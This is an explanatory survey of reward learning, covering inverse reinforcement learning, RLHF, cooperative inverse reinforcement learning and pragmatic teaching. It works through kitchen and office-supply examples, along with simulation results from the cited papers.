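# Learning human reward functions through interaction, and the roles it assigns to people and machines

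## How behaviour can reveal a reward function

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants from what she does, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote as a formula. It is useful because people find it hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can safely maximise. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best plan is to clean up the dirt, dump it back on the floor and clean it up again. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, note that even for simple tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, it is unclear what the formula would be. But someone who cannot write the formula can often do the task herself, or at least tell a good performance from a bad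 one, and either kind of behaviour carries information about the goal.

### From rewards to behaviour and back

Suppose a woman makes herself a hot drink every morning while a household robot watches. A *state* is the situation in the kitchen at one moment, including whether the kettle is hot, whether the cup is full, and which tins are on the shelf. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as filling the kettle or opening the coffee tin. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *reward function* assigns each state and action a number that represents how much she wants it. Drinking coffee might get 1 and drinking tea 0. A *policy* is a rule for what she does in each state.

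Most actions earn no reward by themselves. A person opens a coffee tin for the cup of coffee that comes three steps later. The theory therefore gives each action a *value* as well as a reward. An action's value is the total reward she can expect if she takes it now and acts as well as possible from then on, with later rewards usually counting a little less than earlier ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns high reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two of their three algorithms require the whole policy, meaning what the woman would do in every possible state of the kitchen.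 The third needs only a finite record of what she did, which is closer to the information a robot would have.

### Learning from choices that are sometimes mistakes

The inference needs a bridge between what a person wants and what she does. The early algorithms assumed that she always takes the best action. That is a poor description of anyone at seven in the morning, and it is brittle too, since one slip of the hand would rule out the true reward function for good. The usual replacement is a person who is *noisily rational*: she takes better actions more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with their value. Write θ for the reward parameter, the unknown quantity that fixes which of the possible reward functions is hers, and Q for the value of an action. Then the probability that she takes action *a* in state *s* is

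$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a'))}$$

where the sum runs over everything she could have done. The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0, as *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) spells out, she acts entirely at random, and as β grows without limit she approaches the perfect chooser of the early algorithms. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a reason for this particular shape. If all one assumes about a person is that her choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, the formula is the distribution that adds the least further assumption. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

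Bayes' rule then runs the formula backwards. The robot starts with a *belief*, a probability for each possible θ, and after each action it multiplies that probability by how likely the action was under that θ, then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\, P(\theta')}$$

Take the simplest kitchen. Either the woman is a coffee person (coffee worth 1, tea worth 0) or a tea person (the reverse), the robot gives each possibility 0.5, and β is 2. A coffee person picks coffee with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), which is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. A tea person picks it with probability 0.12. She picks coffee. The robot's belief that she is a coffee person becomes

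$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88.$$

The next morning she picks coffee again. The robot now starts from 0.88 instead of 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.98.

The robot is nearly certain after two mornings only because it assumed a β of 2. With β = 0.5, the same two cups would have brought its belief to 0.73. If the robot assumes 2 but the woman's real β is 0.5, she will reach for tea 38% of the time even if she prefers coffee. About one time in seven, her first two cups will both be tea, and the robot will be 98% sure that she prefers tea. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods use the same β for all feedback, and proposes lowering it wherever the feedback is likely to be unreliable.

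The list of possible rewards can mislead the robot as well. In this example a cup of tea exactly cancels a cup of coffee, so five coffees and three teas leave the robot at 0.98, just where two coffees left it. Most people would say that the woman mildly prefers coffee. The robot cannot reach that conclusion, because a mild preference was never among the possibilities. Researchers call a false assumption of this kind, whether about the person or about her possible rewards, *misspecification*. It need not be large to do damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a mild error about how heavily a person discounts the future, or about how her actions change the world, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. (Biases that the robot does not know about make matters worse still.)

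Even so, the noisily rational model with Bayes' rule remains standard. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same two formulas. They also apply to much more than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues point out that much human behaviour is a choice among options, many of them unstated. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside could have pushed it differently, and someone who switches the robot off could have left it running. Each act is evidence about θ, provided the robot correctly infers what the alternatives were.

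### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

More data solves some of these problems but not ambiguity, which Ng and Russell already saw as the key issue in 2000 and called degeneracy. Their starkest example is a reward function that is zero everywhere. If nothing matters to the woman, every action is equally good, so making coffee, making tea and standing still are all optimal. This reward function is therefore consistent with anything she does.

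Indifference is an adequate explanation only if the robot assumes that the woman chooses perfectly. If she were noisily rational and had no preference, she would pick coffee half the time, and the chance of ten coffees in a row would be about one in a thousand. For someone who prefers coffee, with β = 2, it would be 28%. Allowing for noise therefore helps the robot infer what she wants, because her choices can then count as evidence against indifference.

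Other ambiguities are tougher. Only differences in value affect the probabilities, so coffee at 11 and tea at 10 fits exactly as well as 1 and 0. And β and the values enter only as a product, so a careful chooser with weak preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences, unless the robot knows β from somewhere else. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how far this goes when the data are unlimited. One of the transformations they study is *potential shaping*, which adds to the reward for each step the quantity

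$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is any function of the state, *s* and *s′* are the states before and after the step, and γ is the discount on later reward. In the kitchen this could be a bonus for walking up to the counter and a matching charge for walking away. Over the long run the bonuses and charges cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where she started, and which action is best never changes. A robot could watch her for a century without learning whether she likes standing at the counter or merely likes what she makes there.

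Ambiguity about a person's reward function hardly matters for a robot that only has to copy her. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if it never recovers her reward function. Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion for the standard models of behaviour, finding that the ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. In a new environment, that guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the person always keeps her coffee in a blue tin at home. "She wants coffee" and "she wants whatever is in the blue tin" explain her behaviour there equally well, but they predict different choices in a holiday cottage where the blue tin holds tea.

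This seriously limits a machine that is supposed to help, since help is most useful in situations the person has not already handled herself. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy stand out most clearly from worse ones. In the Bayesian version, the robot's starting belief decides whatever the evidence leaves open. Where possible, it is better to observe the person in more than one environment, as one morning in the cottage would settle the question about the tin.

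### Learning from comparisons

The most widely used form of reward learning today does not rely on demonstrations for its reward function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training the language models behind chatbots, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its usual course. Developers first train the model to imitate answers that people wrote. Then the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and human annotators say which they prefer. From these comparisons a second system, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*, on the assumption that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

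$$\frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)}.$$

This is the same noisily rational person, with only two options and with β absorbed into the scores. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from where it began, because otherwise it may exploit flaws in the reward model instead of writing better answers.

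Christiano and colleagues brought the method to modern neural networks in 2017, with Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of video clips that were one or two seconds long. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and each task required between half an hour and five hours of human time in total. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The fitted model assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since human raters still make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

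RLHF fixes the roles so that the person judges and the machine produces. She never writes the answer or plays the game at this stage, and the machine never shows her its estimate of what she wants. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a 2016 model of person and machine as two players in one game. In this special case, the person can only state preferences. The restriction helps because she can judge a backflip that she could never perform. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparisons are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, not ground truth, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

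### Who knows, who acts, who teaches, who monitors

Everyday talk about "the user" combines four roles that are worth separating. The *knower* is sure of the reward function. The *actor* takes the actions that change the world. The *teacher* chooses actions partly to inform the learner. The *monitor* watches the machine's behaviour and can correct or stop it.

One person may hold several of these roles, or none. The woman in the kitchen knows what she likes and acts on it, but she is not teaching anybody. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) distinguishes a person who does a task from one who demonstrates it for someone else's benefit. If the woman held the coffee tin up to the robot before opening it, she would be teaching, and a robot that took the gesture for an ordinary step in making coffee would misread it. In RLHF the annotator does little but teach, since her choices serve only to inform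 the machine. It is less clear whether she is also the knower. Christiano's raters were contractors who worked from a description of one or two sentences, so the people who knew the goal were the researchers who wrote it.

"Watching" can also mean two different activities. When the robot watches the woman to gather evidence about θ, that is *observation*, and it gives nobody control over the robot. When the woman watches the robot, ready to take the kettle out of its grip, that is *monitoring*. Plain IRL has observation but no monitoring, and at first it needs none, because the machine is not yet doing anything. RLHF has a weak form of monitoring, because the annotator's verdict can change how the machine behaves after further training but cannot halt the answer in front of her. Even so, Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons gathered throughout training, on the agent's current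 behaviour, kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

The two activities can also depend on each other. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever it surprises her by doing worse than she would have done, she demonstrates what she wanted. The machine therefore gets a demonstration to observe only when she is monitoring it and notices such a failure.

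A *role assignment* is the decision, made before learning starts, about who knows, who acts, who teaches, and who watches and corrects. IRL, RLHF and CIRL each make that decision differently. For all of them and their successors, we can ask whether the machine still learns what the person wants if nobody monitors it, and whether learning needs fixed roles at all or the person and machine can share, trade or settle them during learning.

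## The 2016 cooperative game, with paperclips and staples

The simplest way to build a helpful robot with inverse reinforcement learning would be to have it watch a person, infer her reward function, and then act on it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give two reasons why this would go wrong, and they designed CIRL to avoid both. Their co-authors Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell had done some of the early work on inverse reinforcement learning.

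One problem with a robot adopting the reward function it infers from a person is that it would want things for itself. People's morning behaviour shows that they strongly want coffee, so the robot would want coffee too. Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a fuller example on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk. A robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively optimises what it infers will wash its own face and then try to drink coffee, but she would like it to make the coffee while she washes her face. This is easy to fix by giving the robot one permanent objective, to earn reward for the person, and having it use whatever it learns about her wants to serve that objective.

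The other, harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes she does the task efficiently, as if no robot were there. But making coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach someone to make it. A person who wanted the robot to take over would explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare coffee. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or make mistakes on a first cup while she guides it. None of this fits the standard framework, in which the robot only watches her perform the task.

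### The definition and the order of play

A CIRL game has two players, a person **H** and a robot **R**, and the following parts:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

| Part | What it stands for | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world, which both players can see | Kettle hot or cold, cup full or empty |
| $A^H$ | The person's possible actions | Open the coffee tin, point at a shelf |
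| $A^R$ | The robot's possible actions | Fill the kettle, wait |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | A full kettle on the stove will probably boil |
| $\Theta$ | The possible reward parameters | Coffee person, tea person |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The reward that both players receive | 1 for the drink she prefers |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | The probability of each starting state and each θ | Even odds on coffee and tea |
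| $\gamma$ | The discount on later reward, between 0 and 1 | Coffee now beats coffee at noon |

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from $P_0$. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and the world moves to its next state. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use nearly the same definition but let the person move first within each step so that the robot can respond at once.

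The players want the pair of policies that earns the most discounted reward on average:

$$\max_{\pi^H, \pi^R} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Although the robot receives the reward, its policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen. If it could also observe the reward, a single observation might be enough to reveal what the person wants.

Teaching and learning arise because the players share a reward, though neither is part of the game's definition. If a person gives up a little reward now to give a short demonstration that makes the robot much more useful afterwards, it is a good move for the person to give the demonstration and for the robot to learn from it.

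### What the game assumes about the two players

CIRL assumes that the person knows θ completely from the start and that θ never changes. The robot initially knows only how probable each possible value of θ is, and the person knows these probabilities too. Both players see everything that happens, so the robot never has information that the person lacks.

Hadfield-Menell has doubts about assuming that a person knows θ and that it never changes. It is hard to interpret θ in a way that makes both assumptions look natural. On AXRP he considered two interpretations. If θ stands for what would really be good for someone, in roughly the moral philosopher's sense, it may well be fixed, but it is doubtful that she knows it. If θ stands for how she feels today, she probably knows it, but it will be different tomorrow.

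The starting probabilities also matter, mainly because the robot can never infer a θ that they leave out, as with the mild preference for coffee. Hadfield-Menell thinks many failures come from missing features of this sort. For instance, a social network can measure how much people engage with its posts, but it has no measure of how much they regret it later.

Both players act, and the person also teaches when teaching helps. She is only partly a monitor, because she sees every action the robot takes but the game's definition gives her no special power to stop it. Anyone who wants an off switch must add it to the game's actions and their effects, as the same four researchers later did.

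### One planner for two players

Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard because each must maintain a belief about the world and about what the other believes. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because only the person has private information, and it is a single quantity that does not change. The person has also seen everything the robot has, so she can work out its belief exactly.

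The first theorem turns this into a method. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "open the coffee tin if you are a coffee person and fill the teapot if you are a tea person". She follows the rule according to her own θ. The coordinator sees her action and updates the probabilities over θ by Bayes' rule. A coordinator can imitate any pair of policies in this way, so finding the best coordinator is equivalent to finding the best pair.

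The coordinator is a single actor who cannot see the whole state, and researchers call that kind of planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. What the coordinator cannot see is which combination of world state and θ is the real one, so the number of hidden states is

$$|S_C| = |S| \cdot |\Theta|.$$

A kitchen with 100 states and two possible tastes gives 200 combinations. As a corollary, there is an optimal pair of policies that, apart from the person's use of her own θ, depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so neither player needs to remember how the robot arrived at that belief.

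The number of choices grows quickly because, at every step, the coordinator has to pick a rule that gives the person's action for each possible taste. If each player has four actions and there are two tastes, there are 4² = 16 possible rules, and combining them with the robot's four actions gives 64 options. With ten tastes, there are more than four million options. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes a later algorithm that avoids searching through these rules. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still regard exact solutions as intractable in general, although the theorem made CIRL much easier to solve than other games of its type.

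### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the game to ask whether people should choose the behaviour assumed in inverse reinforcement learning. They split the game into a learning phase, when the players take turns, and a deployment phase, when the robot acts alone. The smallest version has one action in each phase.

The person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. She first makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

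On its turn, the robot will learn nothing more about θ, so by the second theorem its best policy is the one that would be best if θ equaled the mean of its belief. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples then believes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, compared with 50 for fifty of each and 15 for ninety paperclips, so the robot makes ninety staples.

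Only the mean of the robot's belief about θ affects its choice here. A robot certain that θ is 0.5 will make 50 of each, and so will one that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second robot would earn 90 instead of 50 if it could ask one question, but at this stage it no longer can. The theorem does not apply while the robot can still learn, because an action that earns less on average may be worth taking for what it reveals about θ.

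In the paper, an *expert demonstration* is the action that earns the person the most on her turn alone. If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. Two staples earn 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each earns 1, so an expert makes two staples. A robot that assumes she is an expert infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her, which brings the total for both turns to 46.92.

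She could have made one of each, which would have been worth 0.02 less to her. An expert does this only if θ is exactly 0.5, so the robot would have inferred that value and made 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She therefore gets less total value by demonstrating her preference accurately than she would have by making one of each.

The same reasoning gives her best choice for every θ. Given how the robot responds, she is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips, with values of

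$$92(1-\theta), \qquad 51\theta + 51(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad 92\,\theta.$$

She is indifferent between the staples and the mixture when

$$92(1-\theta) = 51 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446,$$

and between the mixture and the paperclips when 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies in the interval [41/92, 51/92]. The expert does so at a single point.

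The robot has no reason to change its behaviour in return. When it sees one of each, the mean of its belief is still 0.5, and 50 of each is still the best response. When it sees two staples, the mean is now about 0.22, and 90 staples remain best. Each policy is a best response to the other. This proves the third theorem, that there are games in which a person facing a robot that expects expert demonstrations does better by not giving one. If $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and br( ) stands for the best response to a policy, then

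$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

The theorem establishes only that such games exist, and in this one teaching gains little. Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 with expert demonstrations and about 69.27 with the teaching policy. It would be 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start. Expert demonstrations therefore lose less than half a percent, almost all of which teaching recovers.

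The example shows a problem for designers. The person departs from the robot's assumption because she wants the robot to do well and understands how it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that we should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations for what they teach. The resulting error is harmless in the paperclip game, but it may not be elsewhere. In the game, a robot that sees her make one paperclip and one staple, and assumes it is watching an expert, will wrongly conclude that θ is exactly 0.5 but still make the right thing.

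### Teaching on a grid

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses simulations on a two-dimensional grid to test whether teaching matters more in a larger task. The person steers a robot around the map for the first half of the game while the robot's learning algorithm observes. The robot then starts from a random square and has to collect reward by itself. The reward in each square depends on how close it is to the landmarks, of which there are 3 in some runs and 10 in others. Both players know where the landmarks are, but only the person knows θ, which here is a list of weights between −1 and 1 that make each landmark attractive or repellent.

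The robot learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that applies the noisily rational model to whole routes instead of single actions. Two demonstrators taught it. The expert took the route with the most reward. The instructive demonstrator chose the route τ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta \;-\; \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here φ(τ) is the route's exposure to each landmark, so the first term is the reward earned on the route. φ_θ is the average exposure the robot would expect from someone with her θ, and the second term penalises a route whose exposure differs from φ_θ. η sets how much reward she will give up to help the robot infer θ, and was tuned before the game began.

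On one of the paper's maps, which has two good areas, the expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is and little else. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas, and the robot learns much more about the map.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares the two demonstrators on the same 500 randomly drawn reward parameters for each number of landmarks. The instructive demonstrator did better on every measure. Hadfield-Menell reports in his thesis that with 3 landmarks, the robot's average regret (the reward it lost by not knowing θ) was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With 10 landmarks, the figures were 16.1 and 4.3. These differences are much larger than the half a percent in the office example.

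With 10 landmarks, regret fell by almost three quarters, but the distance between the rewards that the robot inferred and the true ones fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot had learned enough to behave well on this map without learning the reward function very accurately. The experiment did not test how it would behave on a map where the remaining errors mattered.

A follow-up experiment varied λ, the counterpart of β in this method. At λ = 0, the robot learns nothing from the person. When λ is very large, the robot expects a perfect route, but many values of θ share the same perfect route, so the person can't show the robot which value is hers. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ, where the robot tolerates some mistakes and the person can use small departures from the perfect route to teach it about θ.

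The "human" in these experiments was an algorithm that computed its demonstrations from a formula containing the true θ and a model of how the robot learns. The results show how much a teacher could gain by knowing her pupil this well, but they are not evidence that people know their robots this well, or would bother with such a calculation if they did. Researchers later tested teaching with real people.

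### The need to agree in advance

Modelling the human as an algorithm also obscures the difficulty of coordination. An optimal pair of policies is the best that the person and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before she sees θ. The coordinator in the first theorem gives instructions to both, as though someone could program the person along with the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that the calculation could help to train people to be better teachers. They left for future work the question of how two independent actors arrive at matching policies.

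The game shows why the person and the robot need to share a code. Suppose they had settled on the opposite code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". The person would lose at most 2 on her own turn, and the robot would still make the 90 items she wants. Neither player could do better by switching codes alone. With θ at 0.9, the total reward is 82.8 under the ordinary code and 81.2 under the reversed one. If she uses the ordinary code and the robot uses the reversed one, she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 staples, and the total falls to 10.8.

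So a pair of policies can be stable without being the best available. Hadfield-Menell proves this in his thesis with a different game. He adds that there can be several optimal pairs, in which the robot interprets the same behaviour in opposite ways. Even a robot that had computed an optimal pair might therefore misread a person who was following a different one.

On AXRP he described the choice as a tradeoff between information and robustness. In principle, a person could use her moves through a maze to spell out her entire reward function in binary, which would convey more than any ordinary demonstration could. But if the robot decodes the digits by a different scheme, it could behave arbitrarily badly, and some small mismatches would have it working directly against her. A robot that interprets her as doing roughly what she wants learns less, but its errors stay in some proportion to hers.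 He also pointed out that choosing a code only moves the original problem, since someone must now specify how to specify preferences.

The players might instead find a code by practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats over many rounds. In each round the person sees a θ, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees her action and responds. In the paper's solution, the person's algorithm works out good pairs of policies and sticks to her half for long stretches, while the assistant adapts by trial and error. Over *T* rounds the two earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as *T* to the power 3/4 and so becomes negligible per round. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm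 can guarantee a higher fraction, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

This is progress on the question left open in 2016, since neither player has to know the other's policy beforehand. But the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the robot in CIRL never does, and the person again follows an algorithm that the researchers wrote for her.

### An earlier model, with the person as part of the environment

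Two years before CIRL, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had set out a model that avoids the coordination problem altogether. They call it a hidden-goal Markov decision process, a name that Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, had introduced. Its parts are

$$\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G \rangle.$$

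Most of these have a counterpart in CIRL. *G* is the set of goals that the person might have, *A* and *A′* are her actions and the assistant's, and $I_S$ and $I_G$ give the starting probabilities of states and goals. The two take turns, and all rewards are measured from her point of view. The important difference is π, the person's policy, which is part of the problem description, as are the laws that govern doors and kettles. It depends only on the current state and her goal, and "need not be optimal in any sense".

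After each of her actions, the assistant updates its probability for each goal by Bayes' rule, using π to judge how likely the action was under that goal. It then picks the action with the highest value averaged over the goals, usually looking ahead little or not at all. This shortcut ignores the value of gathering information, but the paper argues that it often does no harm, because people who pursue a goal tend to reveal it soon enough.

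The assistant provably does well in one class of problems, where it offers help that the person accepts whenever it suits her goal and can otherwise ignore without penalty. If the assistant always makes the offer that suits the most probable set of remaining goals, each rejection rules out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, it will make at most three wrong offers before it knows what she wants.

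Fern and colleagues also tested their assistants with twelve graduate students in computer science. The students moved through a grid of 49 squares to fetch items such as wood, food or gold, opening a door at each step, while an assistant tried to open the right door for them. Two versions of the assistant saved them 55% and 51% of their actions on average. Opening doors at random would have saved about 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%. The assistants started with a model of users as noisily rational, then adjusted π to fit each user's recorded behaviour.

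Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal model as a special case of CIRL in which θ encodes a goal. They argue that the model doesn't treat the person as a decision-maker in her own right. She may walk through a door that the assistant has opened, but she will never take a detour to show it where she is going, because π does not depend on what the assistant believes. CIRL can represent the detour and be used to calculate when it is worth taking.

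The older model compensates by requiring little of the person, who does not have to teach, know how the assistant learns, or agree on anything with it beforehand. Some of the students in the door experiment took the same path to a goal whatever the assistant did. An assistant that learns π from experience records this as another habit, whereas one that expected to be taught might look for a message in it.

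## Teacher and learner in the kitchen and with blocks

The best pair of policies in a CIRL game requires a person to carry out her half of a joint plan exactly, and to have agreed with the robot beforehand on what her actions mean, but people don't cook this way. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced this perfect planner with a model from cognitive science. People who know that someone is learning from them tend to choose informative examples, and a learner who knows this can draw stronger conclusions from what they do.

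A *literal person* acts as if no machine were learning from her, while a *teaching person* chooses her actions partly to inform the machine. A *literal robot* assumes that the person it observes is literal, and a *pragmatic robot* assumes that she is teaching. A designer usually has to choose the robot before knowing who will use it, so a pragmatic robot may be paired with a literal person.

### How doing nothing can ask for soup

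The person in Fisac and colleagues' model is noisily rational, but the value of her actions now includes their effect on the robot's belief. Write *b* for that belief. She sees the robot begin its action $a^R$, then chooses her own with probability

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big),$$

and the robot uses the same formula to update its belief:

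$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

These equations depend on each other. The value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on how likely the person would be to choose it under each θ, which depends on its value. Fisac and colleagues call a set of values that satisfies both equations a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, and they find it by working backwards from the last step of the task. The person gets no reward for teaching itself, so she informs the robot only to the extent that a better-informed robot will help her more.

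In the kitchen example, a person wants either soup or salad but cannot tell the robot which. Salad needs chopped spinach. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, and only the robot can purée. She wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A pragmatic robot infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A literal robot assumes that she acts as though it already knew the recipe, so it carries on with the salad after the same pause.

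With four possible recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one she wants, the simulated pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| Person's reliability | Literal person and literal robot | Teaching person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but the comparison changes both players at once, and the simulated person follows the same formula that the robot assumes. The results therefore don't show how well a pragmatic robot would work with someone who doesn't teach. The game may also have several equilibria, as with the reversed code for staples and paperclips. Fisac and colleagues point out that people usually converge on the most obvious convention, such as a blue button for a blue object, but their method does not yet model this.

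### Faster planning with a person who knows everything

Even small kitchen problems were hard to solve in 2017 because the coordinator in the original theorem had to search through too many rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to avoid this search.

The planner relies on the person having full information, meaning that she knows θ and everything the robot knows. It works backwards, so when it evaluates a robot plan for the present step, it has already worked out how the robot would respond to each thing she might do next. It can therefore calculate each action's value to a person with a given θ and predict her choice directly, instead of trying out every rule she might follow.

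In symbols, let σ be a plan that consists of the robot's action $a^R$ now and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each action she might take. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ be the value of that plan in state *s*, where the state here includes θ. Her action values are

$$Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s'),$$

and the value of the plan is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H\big)\; Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma).$$

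This is a modified *Bellman update*, the step in which a planner calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The number of options at each step falls from

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R| \quad\text{to}\quad |A^R|.$$

In the earlier example with ten tastes, the update reduces more than four million options to four. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

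The new method also needed less time and memory in practice. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.111. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved problems with six recipes in about a third of a second. Both methods scaled less well with ingredients than with recipes, because each new ingredient gives both players another action. An approximate version of the new method could handle kitchens with about ten billion states.

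The update also removes the assumption that the person never makes mistakes. The designer can replace $\pi_H$ with any rule in which the person's choices depend on the values of her actions, including the noisily rational one. But the designer still has to choose a rule, and the robot's policy is optimal only for people who follow it.

In one of the solved games, the person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two breads) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot begins by preparing meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she waits, because soup also needs bread and preparing it might confuse the robot. Someone cooking alone would have no reason to wait. Waiting means a sandwich here, although it meant soup in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, because the robot interprets a pause by comparing it with what she would otherwise have done. The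 robot would therefore also infer that she wanted a sandwich if she had only stopped to answer the phone.

### When the person does not teach

Malik and colleagues ran a simulation that separates the two players' contributions. They paired each of four kinds of person with each of four kinds of robot in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The percentages show how often each pair made the right meal.

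| The person's behaviour | Robot expects perfect teaching | Robot expects noisy teaching | Robot expects a perfect literal person | Robot expects a noisy literal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaching, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, perfect | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

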